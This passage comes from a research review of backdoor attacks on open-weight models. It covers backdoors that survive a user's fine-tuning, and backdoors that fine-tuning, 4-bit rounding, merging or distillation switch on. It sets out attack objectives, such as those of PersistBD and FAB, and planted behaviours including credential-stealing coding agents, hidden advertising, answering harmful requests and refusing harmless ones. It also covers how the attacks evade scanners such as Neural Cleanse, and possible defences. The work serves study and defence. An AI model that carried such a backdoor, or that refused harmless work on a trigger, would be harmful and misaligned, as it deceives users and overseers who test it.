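*BadVLA* (Zhou et al., 2025), an earlier paper by a different group, reported that its attack was robust to fine-tuning, which this later test contradicts. Zhou, Wei and colleagues explain that the earlier attack relied on the attacker having some influence over the user's training. Claims that a backdoor persists evidently need independent testing, which INFUSE has not yet had.

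The percentages in the table are not attack success rates in the sense used so far. They come from the formula

(1 − backdoored success with trigger / clean success with trigger) × (backdoored success without trigger / clean success without trigger),

capped at 100%, where "success" means completing the user's task. In one real task, knocking over an object, the clean model succeeded 46% of the time without the mug and 45% with it, and the backdoored model 44% and 8%. This gives (1 − 8/45) × (44/46), or about 79%. The score rises whenever the trigger makes the robot fail. An arm that merely stopped would score as well as one that carried out the attacker's chosen movement, which would matter far more to anyone standing nearby.

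The clean model also performed poorly on the real robot, completing only 29% of tasks on average. The highest attack score there, 88.9%, came from a task where success fell from 18% to 2%. In the second simulator, the clean model succeeded less than 30% of the time on three of the four tasks. The results for OpenVLA-7B on LIBERO are more convincing, because the backdoored model completed 92–98% of tasks without the trigger and at most 5.4% with it. The backdoored π0.5 completed 89–92% without the trigger, but still up to 20.6% with it.

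The best evidence for the idea is a comparison of backdoors placed in different parts of the model. With the same model and tasks, the average score after clean fine-tuning was 95.3% for a backdoor in the stable parts, 42.2% for one spread over the whole model and 10.8% for one in the parts that change most. INFUSE's score stayed above 87% after compressing the camera images, adding noise to them, or resetting up to a fifth of the model's parts.

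It is unclear how well this attack transfers to language models. They have no action head, and their layers all have the same structure, so the difference in stability between parts is probably much smaller. A user who knew of the attack could also change which parts are stable by training the vision and language parts harder than usual, at some risk to the model's general abilities.

### Coding agents and reinforcement learning

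Companies often build agents in two stages, first fine-tuning them on examples of completed work and then using reinforcement learning on live tasks. In October 2026, Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through both stages. They planted it in Qwen coding models, where the trigger made the agent upload a file of credentials. They then simulated a developer who fine-tuned the models on 5,000 records of correctly fixed bugs and rewarded them for fixing bugs in 1,600 further tasks. The researchers also developed PersistBD, a method for strengthening the backdoor before release. Without it, the backdoor initially worked on 100% of triggered inputs.

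| Model | Ordinary, after fine-tuning | Ordinary, after reinforcement learning | PersistBD, after fine-tuning | PersistBD, after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7B | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30B | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Nearly all of the weakening of the backdoor came from fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning hardly weakened it further. Zhan and colleagues note that *Malice in Agentland* also includes experiments in which rewarding completed tasks left attack success essentially unchanged. This fits the argument that such a reward gives the model no reason to unlearn the backdoor behaviour.

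But the reinforcement learning was also much lighter than the fine-tuning. Its learning rate was at most a hundredth as high, and it ran for 150 updates instead of 3,000. Training that barely changes the weights would preserve almost any behaviour, so the result may be weak evidence about companies that use reinforcement learning on a much larger scale.

When the trigger appeared at the earliest possible point in the agent's work, the attack success rate sometimes rose during reinforcement learning. It rose from 6% to 12% for the ordinary backdoor in the 30B model and from 34% to 42% for PersistBD in the 7B model. Each rate comes from 100 inputs, and Zhan and colleagues do not know whether the increases would recur.

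A developer could weaken the ordinary backdoor further with more fine-tuning, depending on the data. Another 3,100 updates on the same records reduced the backdoor's success rate in the 7B model only from 20% to 17%, and it then settled at 16%. Switching to records the model had not seen reduced it to 2%. These new records were of failed attempts to fix bugs, however, so their novelty may not be the only reason for the drop. Shen and colleagues also found that new examples weakened triggers in BERT more than repeated ones.

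### Strength and compatibility

PersistBD grew out of a study of why some backdoors survive fine-tuning. Zhan and colleagues measured two properties of a backdoored model. Strength is minus the logarithm of the backdoor loss, so it keeps rising after attack success has reached 100%. Compatibility is

C = (**b** · **c**) / ‖**b**‖,

the part of the clean gradient that points along the backdoor's. Unlike P-Trojan's cosine, it uses gradients with respect to the weights.

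Researchers made many variants of one model. Among those with similar compatibility, the weakest backdoors worked 23% of the time after clean fine-tuning and the strongest up to 95%. Among variants of similar strength, those with greater compatibility generally survived better, though not at every point. If a backdoor works on every test at release, that success rate therefore cannot show whether it is fragile or robust. This may explain some of the disagreement between the earlier experiments on simple poisoning, which mostly began with backdoors that had success rates at or near 100%.

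PersistBD tries to raise both properties while keeping the trigger fixed. Computing how C changes with the weights would mean differentiating a gradient, which is expensive in a large model, so the attack uses an approximation. Let **u** be the direction that raises the backdoor loss fastest, scaled to length 1. A small step of size ε against it makes the backdoor stronger, and the clean loss after that step is

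L_clean(**w** − ε**u**) ≈ L_clean(**w**) − εC.

C is therefore high when the clean loss after the step is low. The attacker minimises a weighted sum of the backdoor loss, the clean loss before the step and the clean loss after it. This aims to find weights where a move towards a stronger backdoor also improves the model's normal performance, so that the user's training tends to move the weights in that direction.

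All three parts of the objective are necessary. Without the backdoor loss, the backdoor stayed selective but was weak, with a 5% success rate in the 7B model after fine-tuning. Without either clean term, the released model uploaded the file on 87–99% of ordinary inputs, and fine-tuning then removed the behaviour completely. Clean data contradicts a behaviour that appears on ordinary inputs, so training corrects it quickly.

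PersistBD changed C from negative to positive at all three model sizes. Clean training still weakened the backdoors, although according to the formula it should have made them stronger, so the gradients at release do not predict the effect of 3,000 updates. The two properties also do not explain the differences between models. The 30B model's backdoor survived half as often as the 7B model's, even though the 30B model had higher strength and compatibility.

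The experiments also showed two other problems for an attacker. At release, the 7B model with the complete version of PersistBD still uploaded the file on 5% of ordinary inputs, which a developer watching the agent work would probably notice. Planting the ordinary backdoor also badly damaged the 30B model's coding ability. The clean version fixed 101 of 300 bugs in a standard test, while the backdoored one fixed 20, and the developer's training did not restore the lost ability, so developers would have no reason to choose that model over the clean original. The 3B and 7B models fixed no bugs before the experiment and at most 9% afterwards, so no one has yet demonstrated a persistent backdoor in a coding agent that people would want to use.

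### What the attacker has to guess

Each method depends on an assumption about how the user will fine-tune the model. P-Trojan works best if the user keeps training the model on the targeted task. INFUSE needs the user to leave almost unchanged the parts of the model that fine-tuning usually barely changes. BAD-BOOM depends less on the direction in which the user's training moves the model's weights than on how far it moves them. PersistBD requires the attacker to have clean data similar to the user's, and Zhan and colleagues drew both datasets from the same public collection of bug fixes.

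They also ran an earlier version of the experiment in which some of the attacker's records were identical to the developer's. In that version, PersistBD kept 74% success in the 3B model after fine-tuning, compared with 21% when the two sides had no tasks in common. In the 7B model, it kept 80% in the earlier version and 74% with no shared tasks. The ordinary backdoor also did better in the earlier version, so the overlap may not account for the whole difference. Still, the 3B result suggests that an attacker who has to guess the user's data could lose most of the benefit.

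An attacker also doesn't know whether users will choose LoRA or full fine-tuning. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) argues that backdoors survive LoRA because its updates are too weak and point in the wrong directions. This challenges the common view that they survive mainly because LoRA adds so few parameters. The paper also derives a strength threshold above which the added weights can overwhelm the model's response to the trigger. If so, an attacker who expects users to choose LoRA also has to guess how strong their updates will be.

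The attacker can reduce this uncertainty by first fine-tuning a clean model to find its stable parts, as Zhou, Wei and colleagues did. Combining the methods can also help. In the version with overlapping data, applying PersistBD to a backdoor with a P-Trojan trigger raised its success rate after fine-tuning from 52% to 100%. Zhan and colleagues leave open whether longer or different training would remove their backdoors entirely. Fine-tuning on pirate-style answers at a high learning rate stopped every version of the Llama 70B backdoor, so it would be an obvious test for all of these attacks.

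### Model sizes

Most of this evidence comes from small models. The largest model tested had 1.5 billion weights for P-Trojan, 1.7 billion for BAD-BOOM, 7 billion for INFUSE and 30 billion for PersistBD, while some open-weight models now have hundreds of billions. In *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (November 2026) report that backdoors that switch off a model's refusals can survive later safety training in models of 7 to 70 billion weights.

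It is unclear from theory whether backdoors survive fine-tuning better in larger models. *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* reports that larger models tolerate bigger random changes to their weights before their abilities collapse. If backdoors behave like other abilities, they might also tolerate bigger changes in larger models, and attackers would need to do less to make them survive. But the same paper finds that the loss still rises steeply when the weights move in the worst directions, and fine-tuning does not move the weights at random.

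## Backdoors that wait for the user to customise the model

The attackers in the previous section needed their backdoors to survive the user's training. An attacker can also make the user's changes the condition that switches on the planted behaviour. The released model then passes its tests, and the user unknowingly activates the behaviour. Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor of 2019 was an early case, since it did nothing until the user added the target class.

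### Behaviours that fine-tuning switches on

*Watch Your Steps* (Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack called FAB (finetuning-activated adversarial behaviours). In its basic version, once someone fine-tunes the model, it misbehaves for every user without needing a trigger in the input.

The attacker does not know the user's data and so rehearses the fine-tuning on other data. At each step of the attack, the attacker copies the model, briefly fine-tunes the copy on general instructions, and measures how far the copy is from showing the planted behaviour. The attacker then adjusts the original weights **w** to reduce

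normal loss(**w**) + λ₁ × planted loss(F(**w**)) + λ₂ × planted loss(**w** + **ε**),

where F(**w**) is the weights after the rehearsal, **ε** is random noise, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance between the terms. The first term keeps the released model's answers close to a clean model's. The second makes the planted behaviour appear after fine-tuning. The third makes it appear after random changes to the weights too, so that it depends less on how well the rehearsal matches the user's training.

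Calculating the exact gradient for the second term would require knowing how every released weight affects every fine-tuned weight. FAB avoids this with a shortcut from meta-learning, the study of how to train models that are easy to train further. The attacker calculates the weight change that would bring the fine-tuned copy closer to the planted behaviour, then applies it to the original model.

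BAD-BOOM looked for weights in the middle of a wide region where the backdoor works. FAB does nearly the reverse, placing the released weights in a small region of normal behaviour surrounded by the planted behaviour. Consistent with this, adding enough random noise to one attacked model raised the planted behaviour from 0.3% to 99% of answers. But an attack trained with the noise term alone did not work, so the rehearsal is essential.

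Gloaguen and colleagues tested three behaviours: mentioning McDonald's in answers to unrelated questions, answering harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones. Each simulated user fine-tuned all the weights for 2,000 steps on one of four public datasets. The table gives the share of answers that showed the planted behaviour.

| Model and behaviour | Before | General instructions | Coding | Mathematics | Medicine |
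|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, advertising | 0.3% | 0.1% | 11.3% | 27.5% | 48.3% |
| Phi-2, advertising | 0.3% | 0.6% | 47.2% | 65.3% | 43.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, answering harmful requests | 3.1% | 55.5% | 89.9% | 94.7% | 92.1% |
| Clean Llama 3.2 3B, answering harmful requests | 4.4% | 11.0% | 42.7% | 24.2% | 22.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, refusing harmless requests | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 25.2% | – |

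Clean models hardly ever mentioned the brand, but they did become more willing to answer harmful requests after ordinary fine-tuning. A company that found its coding model answering 90% of harmful requests might therefore blame the usual effect of fine-tuning on safety rather than a backdoor.

Refusal was the hardest behaviour to activate, probably because most fine-tuning data teaches a model to answer. But when the researchers changed the balance between the terms in their attack on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, the attacked versions refused 5% of harmless requests before training on mathematics and 83% after it.

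FAB can also plant an ordinary backdoor that stays dormant until fine-tuning. In one Llama model, a keyword in the prompt was meant to trigger advertising. The keyword had no effect before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on coding, mathematics or medicine, the model advertised in 40–68% of answers when the keyword was present and in at most 0.4% when it was absent.

### Where activation failed

Fine-tuning on general instructions did not activate the advertising in either model. Gloaguen and colleagues attribute this to the data, whose ordinary questions and advert-free answers directly contradict the planted behaviour. A second reason may be that the attacker had simulated fine-tuning on the same dataset. When the researchers simulated it on the coding, mathematics or medical data instead, the attack was again weakest against users of whichever dataset they had chosen. Correctly guessing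 the user's data or task made the PersistBD and P-Trojan attacks more effective, and it is not clear why a correct guess made FAB less effective.

The user's settings mattered at least as much as the data. These are the advertising rates for Llama 3.2 1B, averaged over five runs:

| User's training | Medicine | Coding | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 43.6% | 12.7% | 26.1% |
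| Five times as many steps | 31.1% | 10.9% | 8.2% |
| Learning rate raised gradually at the start | 18.8% | 1.0% | 13.7% |
| LoRA | 8.8% | 0.2% | 3.6% |
| A fifth of the learning rate | 4.8% | 0.3% | 4.0% |
| Twice the learning rate | 0.6% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| A simpler optimiser (SGD) | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The paper calls this strong robustness, which seems too generous. Most of the rates are higher than a clean model's, but doubling the learning rate or changing the optimiser almost eliminated the adverts, and LoRA kept them below 9%. Perhaps small training steps leave the weights in the region where the model behaves normally, while large ones carry them past the surrounding region where it produces adverts. However, the standard settings are close to the defaults of a popular training library, which many users never change. If thousands of people fine-tune the model, the attacker does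 not need it to misbehave for all of them.

The attack also made the models somewhat less capable before anyone fine-tuned them. The 3B model's score on a coding benchmark fell from 56.7% to 42.7%. An attacker could make up for this by offering a skill that few other models have. Gloaguen and colleagues built a version for Galician, a language that most models handle poorly. It scored 48% on Galician tests, compared with 42% for a clean model. After this version was fine-tuned on medical data, 92% of its answers contained advertising.

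The rehearsals take a lot of computation, and the researchers tested no model larger than 3 billion weights.

### A backdoor that needs a learned border

Some users adapt an image model without changing its weights. In visual prompt learning, the user trains a border of pixels, called a prompt, that goes around every image, and gives some of the model's existing classes new meanings. This can let a model trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, sort satellite pictures into ten types of land. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor that requires both a learned border and a trigger, a white square in the corner of the image.

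This backdoor does not have to survive fine-tuning, because the user freezes the model and learns only a border. However, the attacker must train the backdoor before the user's border exists. The attacker therefore uses stand-in data for the user's task and alternates between two stages. The first stage freezes the model and learns a border, as the user will. The second freezes the border and trains the model on three kinds of image: bordered images with the trigger, labelled with the attacker's chosen class; bordered images without the trigger, labelled correctly; and plain ImageNet images, which preserve the model's performance on its original task.

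With ResNet-50, a standard model, the trigger worked on 98.7% of everyday photographs, 99.2% of house numbers and 96.9% of satellite images after a simulated user had trained a new border. Without a border, the model put images with the trigger into the attacker's class 0.10% of the time, the same rate as a clean model.

With 1,000 equally common classes, a trigger that did nothing would give 0.10%. But the researchers measured this figure on ImageNet pictures rather than the user's kind of image, so comparing it with 99% does not isolate the effect of the border. It is also hard to explain why, in the same test, the clean and backdoored models have identical error rates on pictures with the trigger, when the backdoored ResNet-50 is about four points less accurate on ImageNet pictures without it.

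The attack's success depends on how closely the stand-in data resembles the user's task. In the main tests, attacker and user each had half of the same dataset. When the attacker instead used a different collection of similar photographs, the trigger still worked 97.6% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images matched a clean model's. When the stand-in was a set of faces labelled by gender, the trigger worked 79.3% of the time, but the model classified only 11.5% of ordinary images correctly on a ten-class task. Help Net Security's *This AI model backdoor attack stays hidden until you customize the model* notes that a user would notice such a failure. It also reports that the attack relies on the user following the provider's recommended matching of old classes to new ones, and that there is no record of anyone using it against a deployed system.

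A good stand-in makes the backdoored model more attractive than a clean one to users who choose on performance. With a learned border, the backdoored ResNet-50 reached 91.0% accuracy on everyday photographs, compared with 51.6% for the clean one, because the attacker had already trained the backdoored model on the user's kind of task.

### Rounding the weights

Quantisation saves memory by storing each weight with fewer bits. A 16-bit number can take about 65,000 values but a 4-bit number only 16, so converting a model to 4 bits rounds every weight to one of a few permitted values. If those values are 0.1 apart, 0.26 and 0.34 both become 0.3. Many full-precision models that can behave differently therefore become the same quantised model.

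Egashira and colleagues used this fact to build an attack in 2024. *All-in-One* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) describes how the attacker calculates the interval of values that round to the same number, then trains each weight to stay within its interval. Broadly, the attacker starts with a model that misbehaves and trains it to behave normally within these limits. The resulting model passes tests at full precision but misbehaves again once its weights are rounded.

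In 2025 the same group extended the attack to GGUF, a compact file format. GGUF conversion divides the weights into blocks and sets each block's scale to fit its weights. Changing one weight can therefore affect how others in its block are rounded, which makes the intervals harder to work out.

With this attack, an honest volunteer who downloads the original release, converts it correctly and shares the result would be distributing a model that misbehaves. Anyone who repeated the conversion as a check would get the same file.

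Rounding a FAB model's weights can also activate its hidden behaviour, although the attack is not designed for this. Converting the Llama 3.2 1B model to 4 bits raised its advertising rate from 0.3% to 91.8%, while converting it to 8 bits had no real effect. LoRA users often compress the base model to 4 bits before training to save memory, which might activate a behaviour that LoRA training alone would mostly have left dormant.

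### One model for many kinds of change

Attacks designed for one kind of change to a model usually fail under others. When *All-in-One* reproduced an earlier quantisation attack, the planted behaviour appeared in 96% of answers after 4-bit rounding but in 1% after pruning, which deletes weights that seem unimportant. An attacker who does not know what users will do with the model would therefore like an attack that works under any change.

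The paper, published in October 2026, treats each kind of change as a simple disturbance to the weights. Random noise stands in for rounding, for example, and setting the smallest weights to zero stands in for pruning. The attacker trains the undisturbed model to behave normally and the disturbed versions to misbehave. This takes less computation than FAB's rehearsals because the disturbances involve no training. The researchers tried 13 methods of quantising, pruning and merging on four models of up to 8 billion weights, with three planted behaviours. The planted behaviour appeared in at least 20% of test answers in 137 of the 156 combinations.

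For Llama-3.1-8B with planted advertising, the rate was 1% at release and 97% after one common form of 4-bit rounding. Another method, GPTQ, uses sample text to decide how to round. The rate after GPTQ was 16% with one choice of text and between 82% and 95% with three others, so whether the attack worked could depend on the choice of sample text, which few users think about.

None of the disturbances imitated fine-tuning, but the researchers also fine-tuned the attacked Llama on two harmless datasets, WikiText (Wikipedia articles) and CodeAlpaca (programming questions with answers). The planted behaviour was advertising in one version of the model and, in the other, answering in Chinese when the prompt contained a trigger.

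| Training steps | Advertising, WikiText | Advertising, CodeAlpaca | Chinese answers, WikiText | Chinese answers, CodeAlpaca |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 71% | 0% | 93% | 5% |
| 200 | 73% | 0% | 94% | 14% |
| 400 | 69% | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| 1,500 | 46% | 0% | 88% | 0% |

Training on Wikipedia activated both behaviours within 100 steps. Training on CodeAlpaca's programming questions never activated the advertising, and activated the Chinese answers only weakly and briefly. The researchers do not establish why. One possible explanation is that CodeAlpaca contains normal answers to users' requests, which counteract both planted behaviours, while encyclopedia articles contain no requests and so do little to correct how the model answers them. That would also fit FAB's failure on general instructions. But CodeAlpaca did activate FAB's advertising, in 47% of Phi-2's answers, so the dataset alone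 does not determine whether a backdoor activates. The comparison of Wikipedia and CodeAlpaca used only one model, but that model was more than twice the size of any that Gloaguen and colleagues tested.

### Stealing the user's training data

A company's fine-tuning data may include customers' real questions, or prompts that experts spent months writing. *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2026) shows that the provider of a base model can plant a backdoor and later recover much of this data just by sending messages to the fine-tuned model. The attack recovers only the queries, not the answers, but the provider can get good answers by giving the queries to another strong model.

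Before release, the provider trains the model to respond to a secret instruction by repeating, word for word, a query from its training data that begins with a given word. The provider also trains it to say so when it has seen no such query. At this stage the model can repeat only the provider's queries. The user's fine-tuning then teaches it new ones, and the same instruction makes it repeat those.

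The attack works because a chat model can learn how users write as well as how an assistant should reply. A public product normally shows only the replies, but the backdoor makes the model reply to a secret instruction with queries like those it has learned. For queries beginning with "Please", the researchers compared these replies with the learned queries using KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The divergence was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

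To extract the data, the provider starts with words that often begin queries in public datasets, such as "What" and "Write", discards those that don't seem to occur in the user's data, and collects many replies for each remaining word. The tests covered models with 3 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. In practical conditions, where the provider did not know the opening words, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of the queries exactly. That rose to 94.9% when the provider knew every opening word and how many queries began with it.

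Those figures required a great many requests. The researchers collected 2,000 replies for each word they kept, so 50 words would mean 100,000 replies, and a company that limits or monitors use of its product might well notice. Many of the replies were also partly or wholly invented. Zhang and colleagues score a reply against the closest real query as

match = 2p / (x + r),

where x and r are the lengths of the query and the reply, and p is the length of the opening stretch they share. Even when the provider used real opening words, the average score was only about 0.2 to 0.5. The provider would have a large pile of plausible queries, with no certain way to pick out the real ones.

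Longer fine-tuning makes the theft easier, because the model memorises more. In one run, the average match rose from 0.11 after one pass through the data to 0.63 after ten. The main experiments used five passes. After one or two passes, the match was no higher than the 0.13 that a model without the backdoor reached after five, so a user who trains briefly is much less exposed. Fine-tuning with LoRA gave little or no protection.

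The attack has one condition that the user controls. The loss on a training example has two parts,

loss = −log p(query) − log p(answer given query),

and only the first rewards the model for memorising queries. Some training software includes it by default, including the version of Hugging Face's TRL library that the researchers used. When they left it out, the average match fell from 0.30 to 0.05. The paper's abstract says that none of the defences they investigated was satisfactory, but this one appears to be, at least for users who can change the setting and do not need their model to write queries. The researchers tested it with only one model and one dataset.

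The other defences were less useful. Differential privacy, which limits the influence of any one example and adds noise during training, cut the match from 0.51 to about 0.01, but the model's accuracy on mathematics fell from 14.0% to less than 5%. Users can also ask their model in plain words to repeat its training queries and check whether it does so suspiciously well. This exposed a backdoor whose secret instruction was an ordinary sentence. When the instruction was a meaningless string, the backdoored model recovered about 6% of the queries, close to the 5% for a clean model.

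### Testing before and after customisation

A clean test result for a base model is evidence only about the weights tested, at the precision tested. Public leaderboards and safety reports usually describe the model as released, and a scan by the hub would too. According to Help Net Security, two well-known scanners, Neural Cleanse and ABS, rated all six BadBone models as clean. Users who rely on such results assume that rounding the weights or training the model further will not bring out new behaviour, and these attacks violate that assumption.

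*All-in-One* therefore urges people to evaluate a model in the form they will deploy. Tests also need to go beyond the user's own task. FAB's adverts appeared in answers to everyday questions, which a company that fine-tuned a model for mathematics might never ask. The behaviour usually appeared within a few hundred steps, so users could check for it early in training. They could also fine-tune an unrelated base model on the same data to help tell whether a loss of safeguards was planted or an ordinary effect of fine-tuning, although this would roughly double the cost.

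Gloaguen and colleagues suggest a less demanding check: round the downloaded model's weights to 4 bits or add noise to them, then test the model before fine-tuning. This exposed their own attack, but a clean result would not rule out others. A version of the *All-in-One* attack that targeted only pruning showed no planted behaviour after 4-bit rounding, and neither rounding nor noise adds the learned border that BadBone needs.

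Testing after customisation also fails when the behaviour needs a trigger. Models with the keyword version of FAB, the Chinese-answer backdoor in *All-in-One* or the BadBone backdoor all behave normally on ordinary inputs, even after the user's customisation has activated the backdoor.

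## Models made by merging, distillation and shared adapters

Many derivatives are made by methods other than plain fine-tuning. A user may merge a downloaded model with others by averaging their weights, distil it by training a new model on its answers, or attach an adapter that a stranger trained. Merging passes on a fraction of the attacker's change to the weights. Distillation passes on behaviour but no weights, and an adapter passes on the whole change.

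### How merging dilutes a backdoor

Merging combines several fine-tuned versions of one base model without further training, for example to get a single model that is good at both medicine and mathematics. The simplest methods subtract the base model's weights **w** from each version's weights to find its change **d**, then compute

merged weights = **w** + λ₁**d**₁ + λ₂**d**₂ + … + λₙ**d**ₙ.

Setting every λ to 1/n averages the models. Another common choice is 0.3 for each.

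The toy classifier described earlier gave the trigger a weight of 8. Suppose an input's ordinary features give a score of −4, a clear "no". Adding the trigger raises the score to 4 and the probability of the attacker's class to 98%. Suppose someone then averages this model's weights with those of three clean models trained for the same task. All four have the same weights for the ordinary features, which still contribute −4, but only one has the trigger weight, so it falls to 8/4 = 2. The score becomes −2 and the probability 12%.

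Clean fine-tuning barely changed the backdoor's weight, but merging shrinks it regardless of the training data, so a backdoor that survives fine-tuning may still disappear in a merge. The attacker could plant a weight of 32, which averaging would reduce to 8, but such a large change may damage a real network's other abilities.

### Attacks that survive merging

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether backdoors survive merging in image classifiers built from CLIP-like models. Existing backdoors worked well in a single model but less than 20% of the time after merging, because a small λ, the factor that scales the attacker's change in the merge, erased them. The paper's own attack, trained to work whether the attacker's λ was large or small, succeeded more than 90% of the time. When λ is close to zero, the merged model contains almost none of the attacker's change, so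 the trigger pattern itself has to cause most of the misclassification.

The attack can also affect tasks that other people contributed. In one example, the attacker supplies a model for classifying everyday objects, and the merged model then classifies a speed-limit sign containing the trigger as a stop sign. The attacker has to choose the target class in advance but does not need to know which other models the user will merge.

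This method did not carry over to language models. *Merge Hijacking* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) adapted it to Llama-3-8B, but the backdoor never worked, even before merging. An ordinary backdoor worked 100% of the time before the model was merged with two clean models and 0% afterwards, with all four merging methods tested.

The paper's own attack isolates the backdoor before strengthening it. The attacker fine-tunes the base model twice, once on clean data and once on a poisoned version of the same data, and subtracts the clean model's weights from the poisoned model's. The difference is roughly the change that the backdoor alone requires. The attacker keeps only some of its entries, mostly the larger ones, amplifies them, and adds them to the base model. The attacker then trains the model to do some task well, so that people will want to merge it.

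After merging, this backdoor worked on 92–100% of triggered inputs across three tasks and four merging methods. Accuracy on the attacker's own task was 74.4%, compared with 77.8% for a merge of clean models, and accuracy on the other two tasks fell by at most about one percentage point. Too much amplification did more damage, cutting accuracy on one of the other tasks from 84.6% to 69.8% at the highest level tested. A rival attack that relied on strong amplification also reached a 100% success rate, but its model scored zero on its intended task before merging, so nobody would have chosen that model.

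The backdoor worked every time in merges of up to six models. It also survived when Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the merged model on 300 clean examples, though that is very little training. Success was low when the user gave the attacker's model a very small share of the merge. The tasks were mostly short classifications, and the planted behaviour was a single fixed word, so it is unclear whether a longer behaviour, such as writing insecure code, would survive as well.

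Merging can remove a backdoor whose maker did not plan for merging, as the ordinary backdoors in both studies show. Some researchers have proposed merging as a defence.

### What a student can learn from its teacher

In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model. The student can train on text the teacher generated, or it can learn to match the probabilities the teacher gives to each possible next token. The probabilities carry more information than the text. If a word in the prompt raised the teacher's probability of starting a refusal from 0.01% to 1%, the teacher's text would rarely show the difference, but a student matching probabilities would be trained on it every time the word appeared.

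A student model can also pick up traits that its training data does not mention, an effect that Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025 and called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researcher instructs a teacher model to love cats, has it continue lists of numbers, and discards any answer that contains anything other than numbers. A student fine-tuned on the remaining answers becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

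Cloud and colleagues found that this largely required the teacher and student to share a base model. A short calculation suggests why. Let the base model's weights be **w** and the teacher's **w** + **δ**. For a given input, let **J** be the table of derivatives that shows how each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by about **Jδ**. If a student starts at **w** and takes one gradient step of size η to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

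η**J**ᵀ**Jδ**.

The dot product of this change with **δ** is η‖**Jδ**‖², which can't be negative, so a small step on any input, including a list of numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher's change. A student with different starting weights has a different **J**, so the guarantee no longer holds.

The same calculation shows why a backdoor might not pass to the student. If a weight affects the output only when the trigger is present, its column in **J** is zero for every clean input, so training on clean inputs never changes the student's copy of that weight. The student can inherit only the parts of the backdoor that affect the teacher's answers to the training prompts, even slightly.

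Later experiments mostly support the importance of a shared base, though it is not strictly necessary. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes training a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences from a cat-loving Qwen model. The Qwen student named the cat in 57–80% of its answers and the Llama student in a few percent. Tang, Anand and Paulo ran thousands of trials on small models in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026). When teacher and student were copies of the same Pythia model, 97% of students showed a stronger preference than every comparison student, with a median rise of 35 percentage points. When the models differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, 19% of students did, with a median rise of 0.8 points.

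The effect can also be fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared under full fine-tuning and depended heavily on the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but in only 13% without it. The title of their paper is too strong, however, because Tang and colleagues obtained transfer with full fine-tuning in a much smaller model.

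### Do triggered backdoors reach the student?

A backdoor is supposed to affect a teacher model's output only when the trigger is present, whereas a general preference, such as a love of cats, can affect all of it. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor could still pass to a student model through number sequences. They trained a Qwen teacher to answer in French if the prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students from the same base model to match the teacher's probabilities on about 90,000 number sequences. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. The students never answered in French when the prompt contained a man's name or no name.

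A student can therefore inherit both a trigger and a behaviour that it has never seen, but the experimental conditions made transfer more likely. The researchers kept only the half of the answers most characteristic of the backdoored teacher, which an ordinary user would have no reason to do. They also trained LoRA adapters only on the attention layers, a non-standard choice that strengthened the effect. When a student trained on the numbers themselves instead of the probabilities, the researchers needed 4.5 million sequences, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before ending at 8.5%.

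Tests with ordinary text give mixed results. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) distilled six Llama 2 models with existing backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. The students were trained to match the teachers' probabilities on a public set of instructions, and each backdoor worked less than 6% of the time in the students. Five of the backdoors had worked only 10–37% of the time in the teachers, so those results are not very informative. The sixth is more informative because its success rate fell from 93.3% to 2.0%.

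De Muri and colleagues then designed a trigger made of several common words that rarely occur together. Each word alone slightly raises the teacher's probability of the planted behaviour, so ordinary prompts expose the student to part of the backdoor even though the full trigger hardly ever appears. The attack's success rate in students reached about 60%. The attacker has to guess what kind of data the user will choose, but words picked for one general dataset often worked with others.

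Some of those successes were not really inherited backdoors. One Qwen student answered harmful requests 63.3% of the time with the trigger but also 45.3% of the time without it, so its compliance came mostly from lost safeguards. The results were clearer when the planted behaviour was answering in French, which a Mistral student of a Llama 2 teacher did 68.6% of the time with the trigger and 3.3% without it. A backdoor can evidently pass between model families when the training data contains parts of the trigger.

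*Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms of distillation using backdoors that made the teacher refuse requests. Students trained on the teacher's text refused no more often than models that never had a backdoored teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's probabilities on ordinary instructions refused up to 85.5% of the time when prompted with a trigger made of common words. Some of these students also inherited backdoors with rare triggers. A Gemma student the same size as the teacher refused 42–46% of triggered prompts, and a smaller one refused 17–27%. This difference fits the explanation based on shared starting weights, but most of these figures come from single training runs.

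In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) found practically no transfer of a rare trigger when it was absent from the student's prompts, but they counted only answers that began with the teacher's exact refusal. Mansurov and colleagues never saw the exact sentence from any student, even the one that refused 85.5% of the time, because the students reworded the refusal. The two results may therefore conflict less than they seem to.

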